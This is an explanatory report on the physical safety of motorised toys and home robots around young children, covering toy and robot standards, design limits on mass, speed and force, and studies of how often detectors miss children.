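The Regulation requires that no accessible surface gets hot enough to burn a child. The tests for electric toys are in EN IEC 62115, and the European Commission has confirmed in its answers that this standard covers even a soft toy with button cells and a simple sound.

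*§ 1505.6 Performance*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, contains a useful test. If anyone can touch the moving parts from outside, the tester runs the toy with its motor stalled and checks the temperature of the motor and its insulation. The toy must also run for six hours without becoming a hazard, including in the most dangerous position someone could leave it in, which for a plush robot might be face down under a duvet.

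These tests are for toys that run on household current, so the maker of a battery-powered robot doesn't have to run them. They are still worth using, and so is the drop test in the same rule. That test covers toys weighing up to 4.5 kg, which would include the 2 kg robot that the ordinary drop test leaves out. The toy has to be running when it is dropped.

### Testing the plush robot step by step

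Suppose that the motorised plush toy weighs 2 kg and has two moving arms, a pair of wheels and a battery compartment under its fur. A careful maker could combine the tests in this order:

1. Grade the robot for children under three, because it is soft and children will cuddle it.
2. Run the arms and wheels through several months' worth of movements, then check every gap with the 5 mm and 12 mm rods, including at joints light enough to be exempt. This finds finger traps that develop as parts wear.
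3. Drop the robot while it is running, even though it is over the weight limit. This shows whether a fall can release the battery or expose the gears.
4. Twist and then pull the ears, nose, arms and wheels, pull the seams, bite the thin parts and press on the camera.
5. Try every loose piece in the cylinder, measure any magnets and look for sharp edges and points.
6. Switch the robot back on, if it still works, and hold each arm and wheel until its motor stalls. Measure the temperature of the fur and the motor, and the force on a finger-sized probe in each joint.

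The toy tests do not include the final force measurement. The maker has to add it because the rods measure the size of a trap but not how hard it closes.

Testers should also check the robot with its power on when they test for rough handling, because a cracked housing that looks harmless when the robot is off may expose a turning gear when it is running.

### Hazards that no toy test measures

None of these steps measures what happens when the robot drives into a child. CPSC's summary covers every section of ASTM F963, and none limits the speed or impact force of a self-propelled toy. The section on wheels deals with cuts, punctures and swallowed parts, and the stability section covers only ride-on toys.

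EN 71-1 seems to have the same omission. The contents list published by DIN includes a clause called "Parts moving against each other", which covers folding parts, driving mechanisms and hinges, all of which involve movement within the toy.

Toy standards limit impacts from projectiles. BSI's *BS EN 71‑1*, an overview of the European standard, mentions energy limits for them, and the American standard restricts how hard they can hit a surface. These limits apply to a foam dart but not to a far heavier robot. Covering only projectiles was reasonable when most toys didn't move unless a child pushed them or wound them up.

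The size of the gap depends on the robot's speed. By the formula used for contact limits, a hard 2 kg robot moving at 0.3 m/s would hit a young child's head with about 125 N, just under the adult forehead limit. At 3 m/s the force would be ten times as high, but the robot would get the same results in the toy tests. Fur and padding would lower both forces, but the maker has to measure by how much.

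A small robot can also roll under the feet of a toddler learning to walk, and a tall one can fall over. The stability test in *§ 1505.6* requires a toy to stay upright on a 15° slope, but the toy is stationary, so the test doesn't cover sharp braking or a child climbing on the toy.

European law is broader than the tests. The Regulation requires makers to reduce the risk of crushing, trapping, falls and impacts "as much as possible". If no harmonised standard covers the impact of a self-driving toy, the notified body that examines it will need to borrow a test method, most likely from robot safety or crash testing.

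### What the new EU Regulation adds for connected and AI toys

The Regulation has no separate physical tests for toys that contain AI. Several of its general requirements nevertheless affect them.

A toy with an electronic control system has to operate safely even when the system malfunctions or fails, whether the cause is inside the toy or outside it. For a plush robot, the obvious way to meet this requirement is to use motors too weak to hurt anyone. A robot that relies on a camera to slow down near a child would have to remain safe if the camera failed, so it needs another safeguard anyway. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a learned controller that moves the toy dangerously while all the electronics are working. The toy would still breach the general safety requirement, but its maker could argue that it met this one because nothing had malfunctioned.

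Before selling any toy, the maker must assess its hazards and how children might be exposed to them. For AI toys and connected toys, this assessment must account for children's particular vulnerabilities and should, where appropriate, consider risks to mental health. Cybersecurity requirements come mainly from other EU laws.

If an AI system is a safety component of a toy that requires third-party assessment, the EU's AI Act classes the system as high-risk, which brings further duties. It remains high-risk even if the maker can avoid the outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Software that stops the wheels when it detects a toddler is probably a safety component, but software that only chats with the child is not. The added duties give makers of simple toys another reason to use weak motors instead of child detection.

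Under the Regulation, a digital change to a toy, such as a software update, is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A company that modifies robots in this way and then sells them takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a parent who modifies one at home does not.

An update that the manufacturer planned falls outside that definition, however much it changes the robot's behaviour, but the manufacturer still has to update its safety assessment when relevant new information appears. If a notified body has certified the design, the manufacturer must also report any change that could affect the toy's safety, and the body has to approve it. An update that doubles a plush robot's top speed would need that approval, even though the robot would look the same and still pass every drop, twist and pull test.

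## Limiting mass, speed, force and gaps by design

A toy can pass every drop and pull test and still hurt a child by driving into them. Designers can make that collision milder through the design of the robot's body, without relying on a sensor to detect the child. ISO 13482 calls inherently safe design the "first and most important step" in reducing risk, because built-in characteristics will probably remain effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards "can fail or be violated". Built-in protection also fails, though usually more slowly, as foam flattens, covers tear and bearings loosen. Makers therefore have to check each measure on both new and worn robots.

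### Reducing the moving mass

When a robot's arm swings into a child, the arm's mass matters more than the base's. Designers therefore start by lightening the arms and head, and they keep heavy batteries low in the body.

A light plastic arm can hit much harder than its weight suggests if its motor drives the joint through a high gear ratio. The motor's rotor spins faster than the joint, and its inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. For example, a small rotor with an inertia of 0.00001 kg·m² acts like an extra 1.1 kg at a point 30 cm from the joint with a 100:1 gearbox, but only about 11 grams with a 10:1 gearbox. Weighing the parts is therefore a poor check, and the maker should instead swing the arm into an instrumented target and measure the force.

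The mass of a robot's arm rarely changes with age, but owners and tasks can change it. When a 300 g hand picks up a 1 kg saucepan, the moving mass rises to 1.3 kg, so the measurement has to include the heaviest object the robot can carry.

### Capping the speed

An electric motor generates a voltage as it turns, and this voltage opposes the battery's. On a level floor, the motor stops speeding up when the two voltages nearly match. A designer can therefore limit a robot's top speed through the choice of battery voltage, gear ratio and wheel size, and no program can make the robot exceed that limit. If a robot's speed is capped only in software, an update can raise or remove the cap.

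Even a slow robot can exceed its usual top speed going down a ramp. ISO's 2020 test methods for personal care robots include driving down a slope at maximum speed, as well as braking and turning on slopes. The maker should test with a full battery and in every operating mode, and repeat the test with any larger wheels or batteries it sells as accessories.

ISO 13482 applies a speed limit to a particular point on the robot, combining the motion of the body and its moving parts. A robot that rolls forward at 0.4 m/s while swinging a hand forward at 0.6 m/s hits a child with that hand at 1 m/s.

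### Limiting motor torque

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the most current it can draw is the battery voltage divided by the resistance of its windings. So a small enough motor cannot crush a finger, whatever the software commands. A stronger motor can have an electronic current limit, but that limit can fail. *Safety requirements for industrial and service robots*, a set of slides by Jacobs that predates ISO 13482, classes low-power drives as inherently safe design. It classes a force limit in the control system as a protective measure, which is one step lower in the order of risk reduction.

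A maker might adopt 35 N, a quarter of the adult figure, as a cautious limit for the force on a child's trapped hand. If a finger can get within 1 cm of the pivot, the torque must then stay below 0.35 N·m. At the end of a 15 cm arm, that torque can lift about 240 g, including the arm's own weight, which is enough for a plush robot to wave but not to fetch a drink.

A force limit at the hand is not enough, because the same joint torque produces more force closer to the joint. An arm that can hold 5 kg at a reach of 50 cm needs about 25 N·m for the load alone. That torque produces about 50 N at the hand but 250 N at 10 cm from the joint. A maker has to measure the force close to each pivot or make sure that nothing can get in there.

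### Joints that yield

A yielding joint moves when someone pushes against it. It can have a low gear reduction, so that a push on the arm turns the motor backwards, or a spring between the motor and the arm. A simpler option is a slip clutch, which passes torque up to a set level and then slides.

These joints also help after an accident because a parent can open them by hand with the power off. Some gears, such as the worm gears common in cheap mechanisms, turn only when the motor drives them, so a joint that has closed on a finger stays shut when a parent switches the robot off. A tester can easily check for this by closing the joint on a soft probe, cutting the power, and measuring the force needed to open it by hand.

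Each design can fail in its own way. A clutch can wear until it drops its load, or clog until it no longer slips. A spring stores energy when a child bends the arm back, and may whip the arm forward when the child lets go. A stiff joint that relies on software to act like a spring stops doing so when the power or the controller fails.

### Padding the likely contact areas

Padding lowers the peak force of a collision by making it last longer, even when a child runs into a robot that is standing still. In the simple formula used for contact limits, the pad and the child's head act like two springs in series, so the softer one largely determines their combined stiffness. The table applies that formula to a child's head with an effective mass of 2.7 kg, using an assumed pad stiffness of 10 N/mm and the adult skull stiffness of 150 N/mm.

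| Robot's mass and speed | Force without pad | Force with pad | Compression of pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg at 0.5 m/s | 231 N | 58 N | 6 mm |
| 3 kg at 1.5 m/s | 693 N | 173 N | 17 mm |
| 30 kg at 0.5 m/s | 305 N | 76 N | 8 mm |
| 30 kg at 1.5 m/s | 914 N | 229 N | 23 mm |

The pad cuts the force by three quarters, but only if it is thick enough. Foam stiffens sharply well before it is fully compressed, so a pad that has to compress by 17 mm might need to be 30 mm thick or more. A few millimetres of decorative fabric would do almost nothing in the faster collisions. The formula also underestimates the force of hard, fast impacts, so these figures are a starting point for tests.

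Owners are more likely to remove padding than any other protective measure, because children make it dirty. A switch can stop the robot from moving without its padding, but the switch then becomes a safety function that must work reliably. A better solution is to make the hard shell underneath smooth and the robot slow enough that a collision without the padding is tolerable. Makers should run the impact tests with new padding, washed padding, padding aged under heat and pressure, and no padding.

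### Closing or widening gaps

A designer can remove a finger trap by covering it with a flexible skin, shaping the parts so that the gap stays the same width as the joint turns, or leaving enough room that nothing gets squeezed. Toy tests use rods to check whether a gap could still trap small fingers. Jacobs's slides show Frida, a two-armed robot made by ABB, with a surface free of gaps and sharp edges to prevent clamping and cuts.

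Machine designers usually take minimum safe gaps from ISO 13854, which gives 25 mm for a finger, 100 mm for a hand and 300 mm for a head. These figures are for adults, and the right one for a child depends on which part of the body can get in. A 25 mm gap leaves extra room for a child's thinner finger, but a toddler may be able to insert a whole hand where an adult can insert only a finger, and the gap could then crush the child's hand.

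According to a footnote in the 2024 ISO draft, some figures may not suit children. The footnote does not cover the gap figures in ISO 13854, but a careful maker should treat them with the same caution.

Gaps also change with use. A worn bearing lets an arm sag, and a tear in the robot's skin exposes the joint beneath. Testers should push and pull on the arm while they measure, because a 4 mm gap that opens to 7 mm under load lets in a small finger and then closes on it when the load is released.

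### Bumpers and contact stops

A bumper is a movable or flexible strip that triggers a switch when something presses it. It detects contact reliably, as Jacobs notes, but it cannot prevent the collision. The robot keeps moving until the switch closes, the controller reacts and the brakes stop it, so the bumper has to give way over the distance the robot travels in that time.

If a robot moves at 0.3 m/s and its electronics take 50 milliseconds to react, it covers 15 mm before it starts to brake. A bumper that can move 20 mm then leaves 5 mm for stopping. Stopping a 3 kg robot in that distance takes an average force of 27 N, shared between the brakes and the child, while a 30 kg robot needs 270 N. Halving the speed costs less than fitting faster electronics. The robot then covers only 7.5 mm before braking and needs about a tenth of the force to stop.

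Testers should press the bumper with a small, soft probe at the corners and close to the floor, where a child's toes would be, because a flat plate pressed against the middle would miss the hardest cases. A toddler's foot may have been too small and soft for the K5 security robot to register. Testers should also repeat the test with fluff and crumbs packed into the edge of the bumper. A common precaution against a broken wire is a circuit that carries current while nothing is touching the bumper, so that a break stops the robot just as a contact would.

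Robotic skins extend touch sensing to the robot's whole body. Jacobs reports that skins with a few large soft elements were already available at the time, but that fine-grained skins were a challenge because each sensor needs a reliable connection to the controller. A coarse skin is enough for a child's safety if any touch stops the robot. The exact location matters only if the robot must respond differently depending on where it is touched.

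Stopping may not be enough, however, because a robot that halts with a wheel on a child's foot still has its weight there. It should back away a few centimetres, provided this cannot trap someone behind it.

### What ISO 13482 asks for

ISO 13482 has clauses on robot shape, stability, collisions, physical contact, and the control of speed and force. For each hazard, it recommends ways to verify that the robot meets the requirements, such as running practical tests, taking measurements and examining the software.

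The standard's rules on shape build on ISO 12100, which calls for accessible parts without sharp edges, dangerous protrusions or openings that could trap part of the body. Industrial robots now have similar rules. Their design must keep corners, edges and protrusions to a minimum and allow for material wear and fatigue, according to KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*.

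According to BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to ISO 13482, the standard requires a robot to be stable when it moves and carries loads, to stop safely when it senses an obstacle, and to have a maximum speed that depends on the task. The maker's hazard analysis must also consider people who jump in front of the robot from the side or from a higher level, which would include a child leaping off a sofa.

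The standard lacks numerical limits. It defines a safety-related force limit as the most force that a point on the robot can exert without creating an unacceptable risk, and leaves the maker to work out the value. In 2014 ISO said that no complete, internationally recognised data on collision injuries existed, and that a future edition would include more figures for groups such as children. The 2024 draft has annexes on subjects such as braking distance and robots that use lifts, but none devoted to children's injury data.

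The 2020 test methods partly fill the gap by describing how to measure a collision. They cover injury in a collision, force control during intended and unintended contact, and whether the robot survives an impact. The tester can disconnect the obstacle sensor for a collision test, which is the right test for a robot around toddlers because it shows how bad a collision would be if the sensor missed the child. ISO warns that nobody had evaluated the methods broadly and that laboratories had not been able to compare their results formally, so two laboratories might reach different conclusions about the same robot.

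A separate ISO document specifies how to measure forces and pressures in contact between robots and people. It covers only professional robots, but allows its methods to be used on consumer robots where appropriate. The maker still has to choose force and pressure limits suitable for a child.

Reducing a robot's mass lessens the harm it does when it falls on a child, but can also make it easier to tip over. A 30 kg wheeled robot whose base extends 25 cm from its centre in every direction will tip if a 12 kg two-year-old hangs from its outstretched hand and the hand is more than about 88 cm from the centre. For a 10 kg robot with the same base, the limit is about 46 cm. The designer of the lighter robot should therefore shorten the arm, widen the base or let the arm give way under a child's weight.

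### Foot probes for robotic lawnmowers

Robotic lawnmowers are the closest precedent for a home robot that must be safe around children it does not recognise. They roam without supervision and carry a blade that could maim a child. The European standard for them dates from 2015. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2018) added a probe shaped like a standing child's foot to its tests, and CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2020) added a probe for a kneeling child. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020) sets out the corresponding international tests.

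In the standing test, the mower sits still on a hard, flat surface with its blade in the most unfavourable cutting position. The tester pushes the child's foot probe towards the blade from all around the machine, holding the sole level at any height and then tilting it by up to 15° forwards or backwards. The tester stops when the horizontal force reaches 20 N, the mower's housing lifts or moves, or the probe reaches the blade's path. The mower fails if the probe enters that path.

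The 20 N figure, about the weight of a 2 kg bag of flour, limits how hard the tester pushes, not how hard the mower may push a child. A foot pushed in harder could reach further than the test shows, although a light mower may slide away first.

The kneeling test more closely resembles an accident. The mower runs in automatic mode, with its blade turning, on a surface large enough for it to reach full speed. The tester places the foot probe on the ground in up to ten positions, with the toe pointing towards the approaching mower, and keeps it as still as possible. The probe's sole is about 3 mm thick and has a specified hardness and friction, so that different laboratories get similar results. Each trial ends when the mower has moved away, 20 seconds have passed, or the mower has stopped and needs a manual reset. The mower fails if the probe touches the rotating blade.

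A stationary mower can pass the standing test only through the shape of its housing. In the kneeling test, a mower can also pass by turning away or by stopping its blade when it rides up on the foot. It may use simple sensing, such as the lift, tilt and obstruction sensors that the standard also covers, but it doesn't have to distinguish a foot from other obstacles, such as tree roots.

A standard for companion robots could borrow this method. A tester could lay a child-sized foot and hand on carpet, let the robot drive at them from several directions, and record whether a wheel or joint trapped them and how much force it applied. The mower tests don't need to measure force because any contact with a moving blade is unacceptable. A companion robot has no blade, so its test would also need a force limit.

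Such changes can take years. National standards that conflicted with the kneeling test could remain in force until September 2022, seven years after the original standard. The IEC committee recommended that countries wait at least three years after publication to adopt its version, so that makers and laboratories had time to prepare. The 2018 amendment also supplemented the kneeling test with a sign for mowers in public areas that tells people to supervise children.

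### Garage doors and car windows

Rules for garage-door openers show how regulators have dealt with powered parts that close on children. Since 1993, American law has required new residential openers to reverse the door within two seconds of it touching an obstruction. They must also have a second safeguard, such as a light beam across the opening that reverses the door when something blocks the beam. Both safeguards respond in the same way to a child, a dog or a bicycle.

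It is hard to say how many lives the 1993 garage door rule saved. The CPSC has published a count of about 60 children aged 2 to 14 killed under automatic garage doors since March 1982, or about four a year. At that rate, the count covers roughly 15 years, some before the rule and some after, so it cannot show the rule's effect. There seem to be no reliable data separating deaths under older doors from deaths under newer ones. Openers also last for many years, so any fall in deaths would have been gradual.

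For car windows that must reverse automatically, American and European rules limit the squeezing force to 100 N, which testers check with rods 4 to 200 mm wide. American law does not require automatic reversal on every powered window. Reliable figures for the effect on children's injuries seem to be missing here too. The limit is below the 140 N that robot standards allow on an adult's hand, but almost three times the cautious 35 N for a child. The rules are evidence that a mass-produced consumer product can meet a force limit at low cost, but not that 100 N is safe for a toddler's fingers or neck.

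The garage-door rule is also useful to robot designers because it requires a second protection besides reversal on contact. The rule does so because a door that has to touch a child before it reverses may already have done harm, and because the contact mechanism can go out of adjustment. A bumper on a heavy robot has the same two weaknesses.

### Can a harmless robot be useful?

Many companion robots lose almost nothing by having weak motors and a slow drive, because a robot that keeps a child company, plays games or tells stories only needs to move gently. The main objection to all these limits, that a robot too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to help, therefore hardly applies to these robots.

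Limiting force is harder in helper robots, which must be strong enough to handle objects. Jacobs describes the robot Frida as too weak to harm a person, and its commercial successor, YuMi, can lift only about 0.5 kg with each arm. Toyota's Human Support Robot can handle objects of up to about 1.2 kg, which is enough for a dropped toy, a remote control or a small bottle of water, but not for a full laundry basket.

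Makers of humanoids reply that a stronger robot need not be more dangerous. In 1X's NEO, the motors pull on tendons, or cords, that run to the joints. This lets the designer put heavy motors in the body instead of the arm and avoid the high gear ratios that make an arm hit harder.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A light arm hits less hard than a heavy one at the same speed, and a tendon-driven joint can give way when someone pushes it. But lifting 70 kg, as 1X says NEO can, takes almost 700 N, or about 340 N for each arm if they share the load equally. The limit for squeezing an adult's face is 65 N. The motors are strong enough to hurt a child, so NEO's safety in a slow squeeze depends on software that holds back most of their strength.

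Speed causes a similar problem. If only 1 kg of the arm takes part in a collision at NEO's top hand speed of 8 m/s, it carries 32 joules, slightly more than the whole robot has at a walk. Slowing the hand to about 1.2 m/s would reduce this to LOVOT's 0.7 joules. Few household chores need a faster hand than that, so a permanent cap would limit the robot's usefulness only slightly.

A designer can also change how the robot does its work, for example by having it carry laundry in two trips, or lift with a slow, separate mechanism in its body so the arms can stay weak. Care-O-bot 3, a German research robot in Jacobs's slides, keeps its arm on one side and serves people from a tray on the other. The arm folds behind the robot's back while someone uses the tray. This works well for a seated adult, but a toddler may walk round to the other side, so the arm still needs to be gentle.

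These alternatives do not fully remove the conflict. A family that wants a robot to lift a grandparent or move furniture needs a machine that could seriously injure a child, even with padding and well-designed joints. The maker therefore needs some way to keep children away from the robot or to limit its strength when a child is near.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A humanoid can fall when it loses power, so switching it off does not put it in what ISO 13482 calls a safe state, in which the robot presents no impending hazard.

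If NEO were a uniform rod 1.68 m long that toppled around its feet, it would release about 250 joules as it fell, more than eight times its kinetic energy when walking, and its head would reach the floor at about 7 m/s. It would hit a two-year-old standing 1 m away at over 3 m/s, roughly the speed of the most dangerous crash tests with a child dummy. A real robot would buckle at the knees and might fall more slowly, but a toddler might also be sitting where it lands.

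Low mass and padding still help in any fall. The designer can also make the robot stop more gradually. ISO 13482 describes a protective stop as an orderly end to motion, which allows a humanoid to freeze its arms while its legs keep balancing, and then to crouch or sit down. This requires reserve power and a working controller. If both fail, the motors can still provide some braking without a battery, because a motor resists being turned when its terminals are connected together. The legs then fold slowly instead of giving way at once. Brakes that lock the joints may be worse, since a stiff robot can topple without folding.

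The maker has to test these responses by pulling out the battery in mid-stride, disconnecting a leg motor, and pushing the robot while it carries its heaviest load. A stop that works on a flat laboratory floor may fail on a rug or a stair. The tester should also check that the crouch does not trap a child between the robot's thigh and calf.

Standards have long required more reliable balance control for machines that cannot stand without it. An early draft of ISO 13482, summarised by Jacobs, required performance level (PL) d for stability control in larger robots that carry people, but PL e, the highest level, if the robot was inherently unstable. The 2024 draft has clauses on power failure and on instability during travel, under load and in a collision, all of which matter for humanoid robots.

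A proposal published by BSI called for a dedicated standard for balancing robots because existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address the hazards of actively controlled stability. Novanta, which takes part in the ISO working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

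Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects robots to leave their cages within 18 months of October 2026. The ISO committee draft excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. Makers of home humanoids can borrow its fall-testing methods, but those methods will assume that the people nearby are trained adults who know to stand clear.

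A wheeled base avoids much of this difficulty. A robot with a wide base and a low centre of mass stays upright when its power fails, so a bumper, a parent or a broken wire can safely switch it off. Some buyers will miss the ability to climb stairs, but homes with toddlers usually have stair gates.

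## Detecting a child with sensors

Some home robots have to be strong enough to hurt a child. Their makers may want sensors that make the robot slow down, weaken its grip or stop when a child is near. These sensors protect the child only if several steps all happen in order and in time.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | light, sound or radio waves from the child reach a sensor | the child is behind a sofa, below the camera's view or in a dark room |
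| Detecting a person | software picks out a human body | the child is crawling, curled up or under a blanket |
| Classifying the person as a child | software estimates age or size | the child wears a costume, faces away or stands on a chair |
| Choosing a response | the control program selects a lower speed, a lower force or a stop | the program discards an uncertain detection, or a stored routine overrides it |
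| Stopping | motors and brakes halt the robot | the child is too close, or the wheels slide |

If each of the first three steps works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all three work 86% of the time. Later steps cannot correct an earlier failure. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which tests software for spotting working children in camera images, notes that a system cannot estimate the age of a person it has not detected.

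A robot can skip the classification step by treating everyone as a child. Mistakes about age then do no harm, but the robot is slow whenever anyone is in the room. A maker can also have the robot stay gentle until its sensors confirm that no child is near. This helps when the detection result is uncertain, but not when a child is under a blanket and the system may classify the sofa as empty with high confidence.

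### Children the sensors cannot see

Suppose a humanoid's camera is 1.6 m above the floor, points straight ahead and covers 30° above and below the horizontal. A crawling child whose head is 45 cm off the floor is out of view when closer than 2 m, and a standing two-year-old when closer than about 1.3 m, so the robot loses sight of the child just as the child comes within reach.

Tilting the camera down or adding one near the feet fixes this, but a low camera captures only the shins of a child standing close to it, and a toy box can block its view completely. A laser scanner works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but one that scans a single horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor misses a hand resting on the carpet.

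Furniture is harder to deal with because it can block a sensor's view of a child, a problem that car safety research has studied with parked cars. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a test in which a child steps out from behind parked cars. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulated this test at a range of speeds. The car's own sensors could detect the child only 14% of the time, and the car avoided a collision in 66% of runs. Simulated roadside sensors had a better view. At least one of them detected the child in 99% of frames, and two of them each enabled the car to avoid a collision in every run.

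The car in that simulation lacked a clear line of sight, so better recognition software would have helped little. A camera on the living-room ceiling could similarly show a robot what is behind the sofa. The robot would then depend on the home network and would have to slow down whenever the connection dropped.

### Do detectors miss children more often than adults?

Most of the evidence comes from street scenes, because engineers developed person detectors largely for cars. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on photographs of people in cities. A person counted as missed if the software's box overlapped the correct box by less than half.

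Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults. These included all 24 of the most accurate methods, which on average missed children about 1.4 times as often. The paper gives the average gap for these 24 as "0.07 percentage points", but the miss rates and the ratio make sense only if this means 7 percentage points.

Only about 40 of the 589 labelled people (7%) were children, and one person did all the labelling. The consistency across methods is still striking, but they were all tested on the same few children, so one awkward photograph could have worsened the results of many methods at once.

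In a larger test, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections of driving footage. Two people labeled each pedestrian as an adult or a child, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
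| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.75% | 43.89% |

The detectors' miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. In relative terms, they missed children about 85% more often, so the phrase "20.14% higher" in the paper's abstract understates the gap. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. The detectors performed worse at night, missing 38% of adults and 63% of children, though the night-time sample of children was small.

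Good results on adults are weak evidence of good results on children. Faster R-CNN missed only one adult in twenty but about one child in four. That was still the smallest share of children missed by any of the eight detectors. A maker that chose the detector with the narrowest gap between adult and child miss rates would get CSP, which missed half the children. Brandão makes a similar point about the best method in the 2019 study, which missed children at nearly twice the adult rate but still found more children than its closest rival.

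Both studies suggest size as a cause, because a small body fills fewer pixels. Brandão adds that children bend, run and sit more than adults do, and that they are scarce in training images, partly because they are at school during working hours.

The miss rates are a rough guide to danger. They are too pessimistic for a robot that only needs to stop, because it could act on a badly drawn box that these studies count as a miss. But they are too optimistic for a cluttered room, because both studies concentrated on people who were reasonably close and not heavily hidden.

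### How far street results apply indoors

A child 1.5 m from a robot fills much of the camera image, whereas Li and colleagues included pedestrians as small as 50 pixels tall. If detectors miss children more often than adults mainly because children are smaller, the difference should be narrower at home. But unusual postures and hidden bodies are probably more common there.

Newer detectors still miss more people when part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians in European cities. It compared miss rates when a particular joint was visible and when it was hidden, and found the largest differences for the legs. At one common setting, the small version of YOLOv12 missed 20% of people overall, and its miss rate was 34 percentage points higher when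 the left knee was hidden than when it was visible. The difference for the nose was only 6 points.

The researchers did not separate children from adults, but the result is discouraging for use in homes, where a coffee table can hide a toddler from the chest down.

In the same experiment, the miss rate depended heavily on the confidence threshold, the score below which the program ignores a detection. The small YOLOv12 missed 6% of people with no threshold, 31% at 0.5 and 62% at 0.75. With a low threshold, a robot detects more children but also mistakes more coats and cushions for people, and its owner may switch the feature off if it keeps stopping for cushions. Any published miss rate should therefore include the threshold and false-alarm rate.

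The closest indoor test comes from a daycare centre. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage*, trained a small detector, suitable for cheap hardware, specifically on children. They tested it on 564 images containing 3,755 labelled children, and the basic version missed 7.5% of the children. Pasting cut-out children into the training images, some overlapping other children and some cut off by the edge of the frame, lowered this to 6.3%.

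The daycare results are far better than the street results, probably in large part because the detector was trained on children. But all the footage came from a single camera, so the detector was tested on the same view it was trained on. Companion robots operate in thousands of homes that their makers have never seen, and their cameras move and are often near the floor. Even under the daycare's favourable conditions, the detector missed about one child in sixteen in a given image.

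There seem to be no published miss rates for young children around an actual home robot. Without such rates or its own tests, a maker has no good basis for assuming a rate much below the daycare figure.

### Telling a child from an adult

Many age-estimation programs look for a face first and then guess its age. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial one, Amazon Rekognition, on about 10,000 web images of people, of which 1,675 showed someone under 18. Rekognition flagged 64% of the images with a child and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Adding a language model that read each image's caption raised correct flags to 75% and false flags to 8%.

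The program typically failed when the face was fully or partly hidden. A robot often sees a child from behind or above, and it has no captions to help identify the child. In other ways, the test was harder than detecting a young child at home would be. The images included drawings and statues, and a 17-year-old is much easier to mistake for an adult than a two-year-old.

Faces are also hard to find in the first place. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* reports that a newer detector raised average recall for people from 0.38 to 0.62 on 13,537 images. This measure also depends on how accurately the software places boxes around people, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean it missed 38% of them. But average precision for faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.127 to 0.146, even with a lenient rule for box placement.

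A robot with a depth camera can measure height instead. This works from behind and through most costumes, and a typical two-year-old is only about half as tall as an adult. An adult who kneels or sits looks short, so the robot slows down unnecessarily, which is harmless. The dangerous errors are those that make a toddler look tall. This can happen when the child stands on a sofa, or when a parent is carrying the child and the software merges them into one tall person.

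### Why car cabins are easier

Some cars check for children left behind after the driver leaves. *GenAI-based test case generation and execution in SDV platform* (2025) describes a simplified system, based on Euro NCAP guidelines, that combines cameras, microphones and ultra-wideband radio with seat-pressure and seatbelt sensors. After the driver switches off the ignition, the system has 10 seconds to decide whether a child is alone in the car. If so, it alerts the driver and waits five minutes before escalating.

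A parked car is still, its seats are in known places, and a child strapped into one stays there. A home robot has none of these advantages. In 10 seconds, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s travels 8 m, the length of a large living room. Radio sensors that detect breathing work best when nothing else moves, and a robot's own motion disturbs the signal. Combining different types of sensors is more transferable to robots, because a blanket that blocks a camera's view may not block radar or a microphone.

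### What the sensor standards cover

IEC 61496 is the main standard for electro-sensitive protective equipment, which senses people without touching them. Its general part, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020), sets requirements for design, construction and testing, and other parts cover particular technologies. IEC (2025) updated the part on devices that detect light reflected from a person, such as laser scanners. The standard sorts equipment into types. According to the safety-equipment maker Pilz, type 2 suits functions up to performance level (PL) c, type 3 up to PL d and type 4 up to PL e.

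This kind of scanner is attractive for a home robot because it is simple, but its tests are designed for factory use. A companion standard on choosing and positioning such devices, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2018), covers industrial applications and only people aged 14 and over.

IEC's technical specification *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 62998-1, 2019) fills some of the gaps in IEC 61496. It describes the guidance in that standard as clear but limited, because the guidance assumes typical indoor industrial conditions and test objects that represent parts of adult bodies. The newer document covers radar, ultrasound and combinations of sensors, as well as software that classifies what they detect. An annex on children's properties and behaviour gives data on their height, chest depth and head size. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

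The specification defines a "loss of detection capability" as a sensor's failure to detect something within the manufacturer's stated limits of use. If those limits exclude crawling children or rooms darker than a certain level, missing a crawling child at night does not count as a loss of detection capability. Anyone assessing a robot should therefore read the sensor's limits of use before its performance class, and check whether a toddler at home would stay within them.

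The 2024 ISO draft for service robots lists IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1 as documents it relies on, so robot makers that follow the draft will have to take them into account. Another IEC specification (2023) covers algorithms and how surrounding objects affect detection, which matters in a cluttered living room.

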